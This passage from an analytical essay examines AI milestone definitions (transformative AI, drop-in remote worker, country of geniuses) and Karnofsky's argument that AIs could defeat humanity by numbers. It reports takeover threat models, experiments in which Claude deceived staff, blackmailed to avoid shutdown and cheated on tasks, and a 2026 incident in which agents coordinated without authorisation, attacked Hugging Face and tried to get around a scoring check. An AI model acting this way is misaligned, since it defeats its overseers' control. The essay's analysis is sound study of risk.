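People have also come to use the broader term, transformative AI, more narrowly. Open Philanthropy's 2024 guide describes it as systems that could "match or surpass human intelligence" and dramatically alter civilisation. That description excludes a system that can do all the research in one field and nothing else, which is the kind Karnofsky wanted to include in 2016.

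### How well the other explanations hold up

In 2016, Karnofsky took deep learning, the method of training large neural networks behind most recent AI, as a sign that one broadly applicable method might bring rapid progress on many tasks at once. He thought that one to three more breakthroughs of similar scope might be enough for transformative AI. Deep learning therefore led him to expect transformative AI sooner, but not to expect smoother progress. So the visible year-to-year improvement of AI systems, and the absence of a brain in a box, doesn't explain why he chose a milestone defined by impact.

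Deep learning better explains what happened from 2018, but the timing is still odd. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel says that Christiano's 2018 post seems to have been influential in shifting views. He sees no clear reason why someone couldn't have written it in the mid-2000s. AI Impacts drew its evidence from the history of other technologies rather than from deep learning. Gradual progress in AI probably made people more willing to listen to arguments that were already available.

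Some of the shift may have come from newcomers rather than from people changing their minds. One reader replied to Adamczewski that there were surely people in 2010 who mainly feared misuse of AI. By 2019 they might have joined the community whose arguments he was cataloguing.

Karnofsky said he wanted to set aside disputes about AI that don't bear on its impact, such as whether an AI could have human-like consciousness. Defining AI by its impact helped little with that dispute, because Bostrom had also left the question of consciousness open. It helped more by letting Karnofsky avoid specifying how general an AI must be or how closely it must resemble a human mind.

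His definition also covers both sides of a dispute he had taken part in. In 2012 he had criticised Yudkowsky's organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for assuming that future AI would be an "agent" pursuing goals rather than a "tool". By 2016 he took agents more seriously, because reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, seemed to make them easier to build than he had thought. Either kind of AI can be transformative, which is convenient for ranking causes. But a tool that pursues no goals has no reason to seize power, so anyone who argues that AI might do so has to return to the question of whether it will be an agent.

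A less flattering explanation is that "superintelligence" sounded like science fiction and writers wanted a respectable substitute. This is an inference, since Karnofsky does not give it as a reason, but some of his recollections support it. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which he also wrote in 2016, he says many people he had spoken to found the institute's ideas "wacky" and "silly". After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he got the sense that some AI researchers avoided the subject for fear of appearing unserious.

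But the same document counts against the inference. Karnofsky had expected researchers to ignore or pan Bostrom's book, but it received a great deal of positive attention, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that giving AI the right values was a real problem. So a book titled *Superintelligence* had made the subject more respectable two years before Karnofsky offered another term.

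Garfinkel's account suggests that researchers objected more to the style of the argument than to the word "superintelligence". They disliked deliberately silly thought experiments about paperclips and abstract talk of "goals" and "intelligence", and they found little in the book about the methods they used every day. As he remembers it, the chapter on giving AI goals spends about two paragraphs on reinforcement learning. Renaming the milestone would not have addressed any of these complaints.

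### What became easier to argue, and what went missing

Defining milestones by impact made it much easier to argue that AI is important, because hardly anyone needs convincing that a second industrial revolution would matter. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, considered an argument that people often build on this importance. It holds that the long-run future matters most, that technology will reshape it, that AI will reshape it more than most technologies, and that working on AI is therefore a good way to influence it. He accepted most of the premises but rejected the last step. An Englishman in 1780 who foresaw the industrial revolution could probably have done very little to make it go better for people today, and the same is true of someone present at the invention of the wheel. A philanthropist needs leverage, meaning a chance to change the direction of something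 and have the change last. A definition tied to the industrial revolution establishes how large the change is, but leaves open whether anyone can steer it.

Defining milestones by impact also made it easier to interest people outside the field. In 2021 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy asked whether AI that could replace human workers in most jobs might raise economic growth in rich countries tenfold, from about 2% a year. Several economists reviewed his report, some sceptically, and were able to do so because they already study growth. Similarly, a minister worried about unemployment or a rival's army can take an interest in AI without believing that a machine will become more intelligent than humanity.

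It was also easier to give plausible dates for transformative AI, but its higher probability is easy to misuse. Suppose there is a 10% chance of superintelligence by some year, and half of those cases end in takeover, so the chance of takeover is 5%. A broader term might also cover another 10% chance that AI transforms the world without any danger of takeover. The chance of transformative AI is then 20%, but the chance of takeover is still 5%. The broader term raises the estimate of takeover only if some of the added cases could also end in takeover, which requires a separate argument.

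Writers could now point to many routes to harm. Garfinkel considered three: AI might destabilise relations between great powers, early decisions about it might become permanent, or powerful systems might have accidents. He thought all three deserved more research, but noted that even a mid-sized war might have little effect on the long-run future, and that few human decisions outside the major religions have stayed in force for thousands of years. These routes add to the reasons for caring about AI, but most of them don't lead to AI systems taking control.

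Milestones defined by impact left out everything in Bostrom's argument that explained why people would lose. If AI did most paid work by 2040 and the economy grew by 20% a year, that would be a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution. But no one could tell from this whether the AI systems wanted anything, would cooperate with one another against people, or were hiding their aims, or whether their owners could still retrain them. Calling a system superintelligent did not settle all of these questions either, but Bostrom had spent more than a hundred pages on them.

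The newer arguments were much less developed. In 2020 Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that many of them came down to "a couple of blog posts". He found some more plausible than Bostrom's, but would not have felt comfortable urging people to spend millions of dollars or change careers because of them. He had already warned in 2018 about "justification drift", in which a community stays just as interested in AI while its reasons keep changing. Such drift can be reasonable, because people who find a flaw in one argument ought to look for a better one, but it is more worrying if their confidence in the conclusion never falls in the meantime.

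Some writers at Open Philanthropy later tried to fill the gap. In 2022 Cotra argued that the easiest path to transformative AI probably leads to AI takeover, assuming companies race to train the most powerful systems they can by the most straightforward method. Karnofsky argued the same year that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity by sheer numbers. Both arguments depend on premises that are not in the 2016 definition, about what the AI systems would want and what people could do to stop them.

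## What do "drop-in remote worker" and "country of geniuses" assume?

In 2024 two writers described the AI they expected using comparisons other than the industrial revolution. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, compared it to a new employee. Dario Amodei, one of the researchers Karnofsky had consulted in 2016 and by then chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared it to a country. Both comparisons make advanced AI easier to imagine, but they can also lead people to assume that it will behave as employees or countries do.

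### From chatbot to colleague

In the essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) argued that the chatbots of the time were far more intelligent than they were useful. He thought OpenAI's GPT-4 had the raw ability to do a good part of many people's jobs. But it had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer and mostly answered without stopping to think. He called removing such limits "unhobbling" and described three steps that would turn a chatbot into a worker.

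One step is onboarding. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a smart new hire who arrived five minutes ago and hasn't read the company's documents or met the team. The new hire isn't much use yet but will be in a month. Aschenbrenner thought developers might get a model to that point by having it read a very large amount of text at once, such as the company's documents and message history.

Another step is to let the model work for longer. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Aschenbrenner assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so a 40-hour week of thought is 240,000 tokens. In 2024 a model could use only a few hundred coherently, the equivalent of a few minutes. If it could use millions, it could spend the equivalent of months on one project. He suspected that a fairly small amount of extra training in planning and correcting mistakes might be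 enough to make this possible. The conversion gives only a rough sense of the gap, since a model may do more or less with each token than a person does.

The remaining step is to let the model use a computer as a person does, so that it can join video calls, send email and work with the same software as everyone else.

A drop-in remote worker would be an agent that joins a company, learns the job as a new hire would, and can work independently for weeks to finish a big project. Aschenbrenner thought AI was on course to do practically every remote job by 2027, though he warned that progress might stall. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that this date depended on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner's workers would include AI researchers, whose labour he expected to start an intelligence explosion.

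The phrase is easy to picture because many office workers already have colleagues they know mainly through a screen. It is also easy to price, because an employer can compare the AI with a salary. Aschenbrenner put the world's white-collar pay at tens of trillions of dollars a year. Suppose it is $30 trillion, and AI takes over 5% of the work at half the cost. AI companies would earn $750 billion a year, which would soon pay for the trillion-dollar computing cluster he expected by 2030. Nobody could do this calculation for Bostrom's superintelligence. (Aschenbrenner had a reason to think like an investor. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes that he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays.)

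The term "drop-in" also implies a forecast about timing. To benefit from a chatbot, a firm has to reorganise its work around it, which takes time. If drop-in workers arrive before most firms have finished, those firms can skip the reorganisation and use the AI workers instead. The economic value of AI could then jump even though its abilities had grown smoothly, which Aschenbrenner called a "sonic boom". So someone who rejects Bostrom's sudden jump in capability might still have good reason to expect AI's impact to arrive suddenly.

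### Can an AI simply take over a job?

Only some work can be done remotely. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* used an AI model to sort the tasks in US occupations and found that people could do about 34% of them remotely. A perfect drop-in remote worker might therefore be unable to do most full-time jobs, which is one test in Karnofsky's jobs clause, although it would come closer to meeting the clause's wage test if remote work pays better than average.

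Epoch AI argued that the other tasks were unlikely to become a major bottleneck, based partly on the shift to remote work during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Comment on Barnett 2025*, a reply to that analysis, objected that a model fitted to past changes can't be trusted for a thousandfold increase in the remote workforce. The objection is strong because the pandemic changed where people worked but did not add hundreds of remote workers for each existing one.

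Even within remote work, a job is more than a list of tasks. Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* points out that when AI takes over some tasks, the rest of the job may grow or change. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, adds that tasks depend on one another. He uses economists' O-ring model, in which a job succeeds only if every step goes right. If a job has ten steps, an AI that is 95% reliable at each step completes the job correctly only about 60% of the time. At 99%, it succeeds about 90% of the time. So an AI can look almost ready when people test it task by task and still need someone to check its work. This objection weakens as AI becomes more reliable.

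Onboarding may be harder to speed up. ezyang (2026), writing about software development, notes that a model may have to talk to people to find out what it needs to know. Some experience also comes only from doing the work, since nobody can learn from releasing a feature until they have released it. Even a model that kept learning on the job would therefore often have to wait as long as a human engineer. But a firm might have to wait only once if it could copy what one instance had learned to all the others.

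Developers have made progress on computer use. One Useful Thing's *Claude Dispatch and the Power of Interfaces* describes Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that works with a person's files and applications and can control the mouse and keyboard when it has no other way to access them. But in a conversation published by the media company Every, a speaker whose firm had given each employee an AI agent said that getting an agent was easy and making it a great worker was "pretty hard".

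Colleagues may not treat the agent as one of them, either. OpenAI staff connected ChatGPT to the company's messaging system, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that people disliked requests for help from a coworker's ChatGPT, even when they would happily have done the same work for the coworker (quoted in Willison, 2026). That is an obstacle to onboarding, because a new hire learns much of the job from colleagues who are willing to help.

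### Amodei's six properties

Amodei dislikes the term "AGI". *Machines of Loving Grace*, his essay of October 2024 about how AI could make the world better, uses "powerful AI" instead. He repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay about the risks. Powerful AI is a model, or perhaps several working together, with six properties:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing.
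2. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, from ordering materials to directing experiments, with more skill than the most capable humans.
3. It can work by itself on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when necessary.
4. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. Its developer can run millions of copies on the computers used for training, and each copy works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
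6. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people would.

He summarises this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". All six properties are abilities, so powerful AI is a milestone defined by capability. The country could exist for some time before the economy looked any different.

Amodei treats the effects as a separate question. He argues that even a country of geniuses would have to wait for cells to grow and for factories to build hardware. Extra intelligence doesn't help much when something else is scarce, just as more pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes. He guesses that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, but he is very sceptical that it could compress a century into one year.

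### Is the country a superintelligence?

The country of geniuses resembles all three of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence, and speed is the simplest match. At 100 times human speed, a copy could do a year's thinking in less than four days. That is slow compared with the emulation Bostrom imagines, but it surely counts, since Pablo gives no minimum speed in *Speed superintelligence*.

It is less certain that Amodei's AI would be superintelligent in quality. *Quality superintelligence* uses a typical human mind as its standard of comparison. A Nobel Prize winner is already far from typical, and no human works at that level in most fields at once. But Amodei requires his AI only to be smarter than such people, whereas Bostrom's general definition of superintelligence requires a much larger lead. One copy running at human speed might be only a little better than the best specialist in each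 field, a far smaller gap than the one between people and chimpanzees.

Whether millions of copies of an AI form a collective superintelligence depends on how well they work together. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* claimed that the number of geniuses hardly matters in science. By his count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, which he attributed to science becoming too large to organise well. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. On either explanation, a million geniuses would achieve much less than a million times what one could. Bostrom thought copies of an AI could share goals and perhaps memories, which might make them easier to organise than people, but they would face the same shortage of easy discoveries.

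The country as a whole very probably meets Bostrom's 2014 definition. If the copies coordinate well, it could also meet the stricter standard of Genewein and colleagues. Arena Magazine's *Life Liberty and Superintelligence* notes that other people might call powerful AI "artificial general intelligence" or even "artificial superintelligence". Amodei himself writes in 2026 of everyone having a "superintelligent genius in their pocket". "Powerful AI" therefore mostly describes superintelligence in more familiar words, and an argument that begins with it still assumes superintelligence. The drop-in remote worker, by contrast, only has to match a competent employee.

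### The security adviser's problem

In the 2026 essay, Amodei asks readers to suppose that a literal country of geniuses appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. It has 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. (This is a higher standard than the one in his definition.) He first mentions that AI can operate hundreds of times faster than people, then gives the country ten cognitive actions for every one that others take. The reader is the national security adviser of a major state and has to decide what to worry about. Amodei lists five risks:

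1. Autonomy: the country has hostile goals and uses weapons, hacking, persuasion or manufacturing to dominate the world.
2. Misuse for destruction: the country follows orders, like a nation of mercenaries, and terrorists use some of its people to cause far more damage than they could alone.
3. Misuse for seizing power: a dictator or a company controls the whole country and uses it to dominate everyone else.
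4. Economic disruption: the country trades peacefully, but it causes mass unemployment or concentrates wealth.
5. Indirect effects: the new technology changes the world so quickly that societies become unstable.

Only the first is a takeover by AI systems. In the second and third, the danger comes from the people the geniuses obey. Amodei thinks the adviser would probably describe the country as the most serious national security threat in a century, and Fortune (2026) centred its coverage on that line. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote the essay to jar people and start a public debate.

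On autonomy, Amodei claims that the country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. He answers the objection that the geniuses have no bodies by saying that they could take control of existing robots, such as self-driving cars, or design new ones. He adds that they might not need robots, since people often carry out the wishes of someone they have never met.

The claim is plausible for the country he describes, but the set-up makes it easier to accept. The country appears all at once, and no other country has geniuses of its own. The scenario therefore assumes the sudden, unrivalled lead that Bostrom's argument needed and Garfinkel doubted, although elsewhere in the essay Amodei describes AI's abilities as increasing smoothly. If five companies built such countries within a few months of one another, each would face four opponents of similar strength. Amodei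 accepts that strength is relative when he discusses dictators, since he thinks a state could defend itself against a country of geniuses only with a comparable one.

He doesn't expect rivalry among AI systems to be a reliable protection. Companies use similar training methods, which could fail in the same way at the same time, and many systems may derive from a few base models. An AI that helps build its successor might also let the leading developer pull further ahead. These are good reasons to doubt that a balance of power would last, but they are additional premises that don't follow from the image of a country.

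Tech Trenches' *The Country of Geniuses That Doesn't Exist* makes a more practical objection and accuses Amodei of imitating the hype of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It says the prediction might suit a world with perfect infrastructure and unlimited computing, but that ordinary workplaces are very different. Amodei agrees that adoption will take years in some firms, but replies that the delay only gives people more time. The objection is much stronger against his forecast that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years than against his fear of takeover, because a hostile AI would not need every office to have adopted it.

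### Would the geniuses choose to take over?

Amodei rejects two opposite answers. One is that AI will never do anything dangerous unprompted, because companies train it to follow instructions. He cites experiments on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as evidence against this. After training on data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, Claude deceived and undermined the company's employees. When researchers told it that it would be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Critics call such experiments artificial. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that developers notice only afterwards, and that one worrying result came from real production training environments. In that case, Claude cheated on tasks despite instructions not to, then began to behave like a "bad person" in other ways.

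The other answer is that training will inevitably produce an AI that seeks power, since power helps with almost any goal. This is close to Bostrom's instrumental convergence, though Bostrom did not claim that catastrophe was inevitable. Amodei objects that this argument assumes an AI that pursues one narrow goal by whatever means work best. Anthropic's researchers have found that models instead pick up many humanlike motivations and characters from the text they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among them. He therefore denies that misalignment is inevitable "or even probable, from first principles".

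He still considers it a real risk. An AI might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, conclude that humanity deserves to die for how it treats animals, or decide that it is playing a video game in which it must defeat everyone else. His argument doesn't require any one of these stories to be likely, because he expects some strange behaviours to persist and some to be destructive, and he thinks developers have poor control over which ones emerge. This is easier to defend than a claim of inevitability, but it supports a weaker conclusion, and he doesn't give a probability.

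Testing may not settle the matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and a model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings so that it believed nobody was evaluating it. This is some evidence for one part of the treacherous turn, that good behaviour in a test may not last outside it. It is also evidence that researchers can sometimes detect the difference, which Bostrom feared they could not do with a superintelligence.

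### Loyalty, law, borders and a common will

LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a review of AI metaphors, argues that comparisons can affect policy and that people should notice when they use one. In *The Metaphor is the Message*, Brake gives the example of Altman comparing the resources needed to train a model with those needed to raise a child. Brake accepts that both are expensive but objects to the suggestion that they are therefore equally worth the expense.

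Calling an AI a worker suggests that an employer can manage it like one. Most employees want their wages and fear dismissal or prison, so a company can trust them with its accounts without knowing much about their characters. An AI system has no obvious need for wages, and a court can't send it to prison. Any loyalty it has comes from training, which the developer controls and the employer usually doesn't. Unlike human employees, who differ in character, a thousand copies of one model may all share the same flaw, and rival firms might even employ the same model.

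People once objected loudly to this comparison. Glasswings' *Will Your AI Teammate Bring Bagels to Standup?* (2026) notes that in 2024 the head of the software company Lattice predicted "digital workers", and that the company reportedly cancelled its AI employee features after a backlash. The author suspects the same post would draw little reaction now. The comparison may also influence what companies build. A developer who sets out to replace an employee will probably build an agent with broad access and long-running goals, even where one of Drexler's narrower services could do the work.

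A country has borders, so other states can watch it, blockade it or threaten to retaliate. Someone could also find a datacentre and cut its power, but people can copy a model to other datacentres, and customers all over the world would be using it inside their own firms and governments. Amodei also doubts that nuclear deterrence would hold against a state that owned a country of geniuses. The AI might find hidden submarines, or the state might win through surveillance and propaganda without giving its victims a clear moment to strike back.

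The most important assumption is that the geniuses would act together. Amodei acknowledges that their motives could range from obedient to alien, but talk of what "the country" intends still suggests a shared goal. Copies of one model may well share dispositions, but different customers would give them conflicting instructions. A shared flaw could make millions of them fail in the same way without coordinating, and that could do enormous damage. To take over, however, they would also have to cooperate, and keep cooperating while people tried to stop them.

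*Dario Amodei’s “Machines of Loving Grace” sound incredibly dangerous, for Humans*, a forum post, reverses the comparison by imagining humans inside a datacentre run by less intelligent beings. It presents it as plausible that the humans would plan carefully and take control of the world outside. That is probably plausible for humans, but we naturally assume that people in that position would want to get out, and whether AI systems would want the same is the point in dispute.

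## Could AIs no smarter than people win by numbers?

Karnofsky argued in 2022 that AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity by numbers if they all tried to. In his Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he supposes that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AI systems that cooperate to overthrow humanity. He leaves the reason to later posts and asks only whether such systems could win. By winning he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone, which is much harder than misleading people or taking their jobs.

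Karnofsky's post is the fullest attempt to argue for takeover without superintelligence. He thinks Bostrom's cognitive superpowers would be enough for AIs to win, but that AIs could also win without them. In his scenario, each AI can do roughly what a person can do from a computer, and the AIs win because there are so many of them. He compares them to a fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet, about as numerous as we are, who try to bring down our civilisation using only the internet.

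### Counting the copies

The argument starts from the fact that training an AI costs far more than running it, just as Microsoft spent far more on developing Windows than anyone spends on using it. Whoever trains the first human-level AI will therefore already have the chips to run a great many copies. Computing work is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Starting from Cotra's biological anchors report, Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 FLOP and that one copy needs 10^14 FLOP per second:

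10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP per second = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each. This number is about 6% of the world's working-age population of 5 billion, and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves. Karnofsky treats it as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more chips and look for ways to run on less computing power.

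He chose both figures to fit an early arrival, around 2036. His figure for the compute needed to run each AI is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and using hers instead would cut the population to about 30 million. But her central estimate for training compute was also far higher than his, so using both of her figures would give a larger population than his do.

The number of copies depends heavily on the size of the training run. As of September 2025, Epoch AI's largest published estimate for an actual training run was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If each copy needs the same amount of computing as before, that would run only about 160,000 copies for a year. This is about the workforce of a big company, which no one expects to defeat the rest of the world. So if human-level AI takes less computing to train, it may arrive sooner, but the computing used to train it would run far fewer copies.

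### Why the stock of chips matters more

The size of a training run is a poor guide to how many copies could run at once, because it is the total computing done over some period on only some of the world's chips. If Karnofsky's imagined run took 100 days, the same chips could run more than a billion copies at once. The developer and its rivals would probably own other chips, and they would keep buying more.

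Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) of Epoch AI estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that the chips OpenAI used to serve its customers could do about 10^25 FLOP a day. At that rate, they would do as much computing as the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run every 50 days. Using Karnofsky's figure for the compute each copy needs, they could support more than a million copies over a year, instead of 160,000.

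*Counting AGIs*, a forum post comparing several such estimates, says the general method is to divide the computing available by the computing that one AI worker needs. The amount each worker needs is much harder to estimate. One approach is to assume that a worker needs as much computing as a human brain, for which Carlsmith's best guess was about 10^15 FLOP per second. On that assumption, Denain and colleagues estimated that OpenAI could run only about 100,000 workers.

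Denain and colleagues preferred to compare tokens. OpenAI's models could produce about 19 trillion a day. A person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. (Aschenbrenner assumed a slower rate, at which a person takes a week to think that many.) Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers, but GPT-5 often uses more tokens than a person would on the same job. For software tasks that take a person an hour, it typically needed between 100,000 and a million, which cuts the number of workers to between 2.4 million and 24 million. Combining the two methods, they arrived at 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

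OpenAI owns only a small part of the world's chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world had more than 15 million "H100 equivalents" in January 2026, about 31 times the stock behind the estimate for OpenAI. This unit compares other AI chips with Nvidia's H100. The table scales the results up, assuming that every chip runs AI workers as efficiently as OpenAI's did.

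| Computing available | Needs of one worker | Number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's training run, 10^30 FLOP | 10^14 FLOP per second | 300 million for a year |
| Training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^14 FLOP per second | 160,000 for a year |
| OpenAI's chips for customers, 2025 | 10^15 FLOP per second | 100,000 |
| OpenAI's chips for customers, 2025 | Tokens for a day's work | 7 million |
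| World's AI chips, January 2026 | 10^14 FLOP per second | 36 million |
| World's AI chips, January 2026 | Tokens for a day's work | 220 million |

The last figure is close to Karnofsky's, but its interval runs from about 12 million to more than 9 billion. A rougher calculation on a personal blog, 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), gives only 6.8 million AI employees for the whole world. It assumes fewer chips, less output per chip, and a 40-hour week for each AI employee.

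None of these workers can yet replace a person. Denain and colleagues counted them only for tasks that AI could already do, and a human-level AI might need much more computing. According to *Counting AGIs*, the computing needed to run a model grows with the square root of the computing used to train it, under a standard rule for training language models efficiently. If a developer used 100 times as much computing for training, each copy would need ten times as much to run, so the training chips could support only ten times as many copies. If a model needed 1,000 times as many tokens as a person, the population would be 1,000 times smaller.

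But the amount of hardware is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's total stock rose from 103,000 H100 equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025, roughly quadrupling each year. At that pace it would grow about a thousandfold in five years, though OpenAI may not keep it up. It is therefore reasonable to plan for an AI population in the hundreds of millions by 2036, and it could come sooner.

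### All the AIs against all the people

In Bostrom's argument, whether the leading AI gains a decisive strategic advantage depends on how far it is ahead of its rivals. For Karnofsky, "what matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans." Karnofsky's argument therefore doesn't need two of the hardest steps in Bostrom's, because no AI has to jump ahead of the others and no developer has to win a race.

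Suppose ten companies each run 30 million copies of equally capable AIs. No company has a decisive strategic advantage, since the other nine are just as strong. But if all the copies cooperate against humanity, people face 300 million opponents. If only the copies at two companies rebel, people face 60 million, and the other 240 million may help stop them. The threat therefore depends on how many copies would join a rebellion, which can't be calculated from the number of chips.

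Karnofsky avoids assuming a sudden lead, but he has to assume a very large coalition. Bostrom didn't need a coalition, because his single dominant AI could act alone.

Karnofsky can suppose that 300 million AIs could defeat the world without assuming that they form a collective superintelligence. An army can beat a larger population without being better than it at science, law or poetry. To count as a collective superintelligence, the AIs, like the million clerks, would need far greater speed or better organisation as well as numbers.

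### Would they act together?

Karnofsky thinks that anyone who accepts that AIs could defeat humanity should already be worried, before hearing why they might want to. Few things could end civilisation if they "tried", so he would ask why AI wouldn't be dangerous. This shifts the burden of proof too quickly. Everyone under 40 could probably defeat everyone over 40, but nobody worries about it, because people under 40 have no common plan and love many of the people they would have to fight. The ability to win is alarming only in a group that might plausibly unite. Karnofsky could fairly reply that we have thousands of years of experience with young people and very little with AI.

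AIs have some advantages in uniting. Copies of one model have the same training, so each can predict fairly well what another will do. They can also exchange long documents in seconds. In a footnote, Karnofsky says he doesn't go into detail about how AIs would coordinate, but suggests they could simply email one another.

Sending messages would probably be easier for the plotters than knowing whom to trust, agreeing on when to act, and keeping the plan secret until then. Bostrom's single AI has to hide only its own intentions, whereas 300 million AIs would have to keep a secret while working for different employers, many of whom will test them. Having more AIs makes them stronger, but it also gives people many more opportunities to catch them. If people offered some copies a fake chance to rebel and even one took it, people would learn something about all the others, because the copies are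 so alike.

Karnofsky expects people to catch some of them. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which most rebels join in only when they see a real chance of winning. There are usually warning signs, but people can go from not fighting to fighting very quickly. He doubts that scattered incidents would make the whole world stop using AI. He may well be right, but people could still learn from those incidents, since a developer can retrain or replace a model without giving up AI.

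### Resources and the off switch

AI workers run on machines that people own and can switch off. Karnofsky replies that the AIs would need a base that people could not easily shut down. They might get one with the help of human allies, with money they had earned, or by secretly using the servers of companies that thought the AIs were working normally. Such a base might be dangerous enough to make governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

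A population of AIs large enough to win by numbers would be hard to hide. The world's AI chips draw more than 10 gigawatts, roughly twice as much power as New York City, according to The Decoder. By Karnofsky's figure for the compute each copy needs, a hidden site with 10,000 H100 equivalents would hold about 24,000 copies. They could do serious harm, but people would far outnumber them. To win by numbers, most of the AIs would have to stay where people had put them and appear to do their jobs until they rebelled.

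The AIs would also need people for a long time to repair power lines, replace failed chips and run the factories that make new ones. Karnofsky expects that companies and armies will by then have connected AIs to large numbers of robots, vehicles and weapons, because it is profitable. That would make the AIs' lack of bodies matter much less. Without those connections, they would have to depend on human helpers, who might change their minds or go to the police.

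He also considers a more careful world, where human-level AI is allowed to use only a tiny share of the computers. Carl Shulman, a researcher Karnofsky consulted, describes the spare computers as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One escaped AI could rent some of them, earn money and rent more, with little competition from other AIs. Limiting the number of copies would therefore be safer only if people also controlled who could use the spare computers. This is a good point about policy, but the escaped AI would have to grow from one copy to millions before anyone noticed.

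### Rival states in 2036

Karnofsky's sketch leaves out most of the politics of 2036. At 2021 prices, 10^30 FLOP would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. Chips have become cheaper since, but a project near that size would surely involve governments. The United States and China already compete over chips, and each would see the other's human-level AI as a threat. Each might use copies of its AI to design weapons or watch its own citizens before using the copies for general research.

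Rivalry between states could give people some protection. Two hostile states would train their AIs separately, guard them closely and look for signs of sabotage. An AI built to serve one army would not obviously side with an AI built to serve another. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between human owners gives no protection if the AIs on both sides prefer each other to their owners. This is true, but he assumes that preference from the start, and separate training makes it less likely.

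Rivalry would make things worse in other ways. A state that was behind might skip safety work to catch up. It might also fortify new data centres against enemy missiles, equip them with their own power supplies, and give its AIs control of weapons. These are close to the safe property and military resources that the AIs in Karnofsky's scenario would otherwise have to acquire for themselves.

Turning a huge number of copies into power would take time, too. A manager who suddenly received a million new employees couldn't find useful work for them all within a week. Even excellent research needs prototypes, factories and often regulatory approval before it becomes a product. The first developer might have only a year or two before others caught up, so its copies might never turn their numbers into overwhelming resources. But Karnofsky's argument doesn't depend on their doing so that quickly.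 Copies at rival developers count towards the total, and AIs that hold important positions may not need hundreds of millions of colleagues.

### What 1,200 agents did in July 2026

Until recently, people had to discuss coordination among AIs almost entirely in the abstract. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated and published their findings that August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

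OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents computer-security tasks and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents found one another and set up an unauthorised message board. In less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

The agents were surprisingly well organised. They divided up work, passed unfinished projects to successors and adopted rules for sharing equipment. When Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinator. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, because the results might help the others. The investigators saw no sign of free-riding.

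The agents also failed in ways that large groups of people do. They raised false alarms, quarrelled over shared equipment and made confident predictions that turned out wrong. Within four hours they had a general way to produce correct answers, according to Greenblatt's summary. But they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they spent days trying to get around that check. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never included it. The hundreds of agents had spread this mistake to one another instead of correcting it.

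The incident supports Karnofsky's argument by providing strong evidence that separate AIs can coordinate without permission or instruction. It also shows that different models may cooperate, since about 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased OpenAI model and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. However, both models came from the same developer, so the incident is little evidence that the AIs of rival companies or states would unite. It also involved only 1,200 agents, far fewer than 300 million.

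The agents seem to have united mainly because they all faced the same kind of test, and they showed no sign of wanting to overthrow humanity. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in learning about or gaining access to the scoring program, while only 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. The categories overlap, and the researchers did not have time to check the results carefully.

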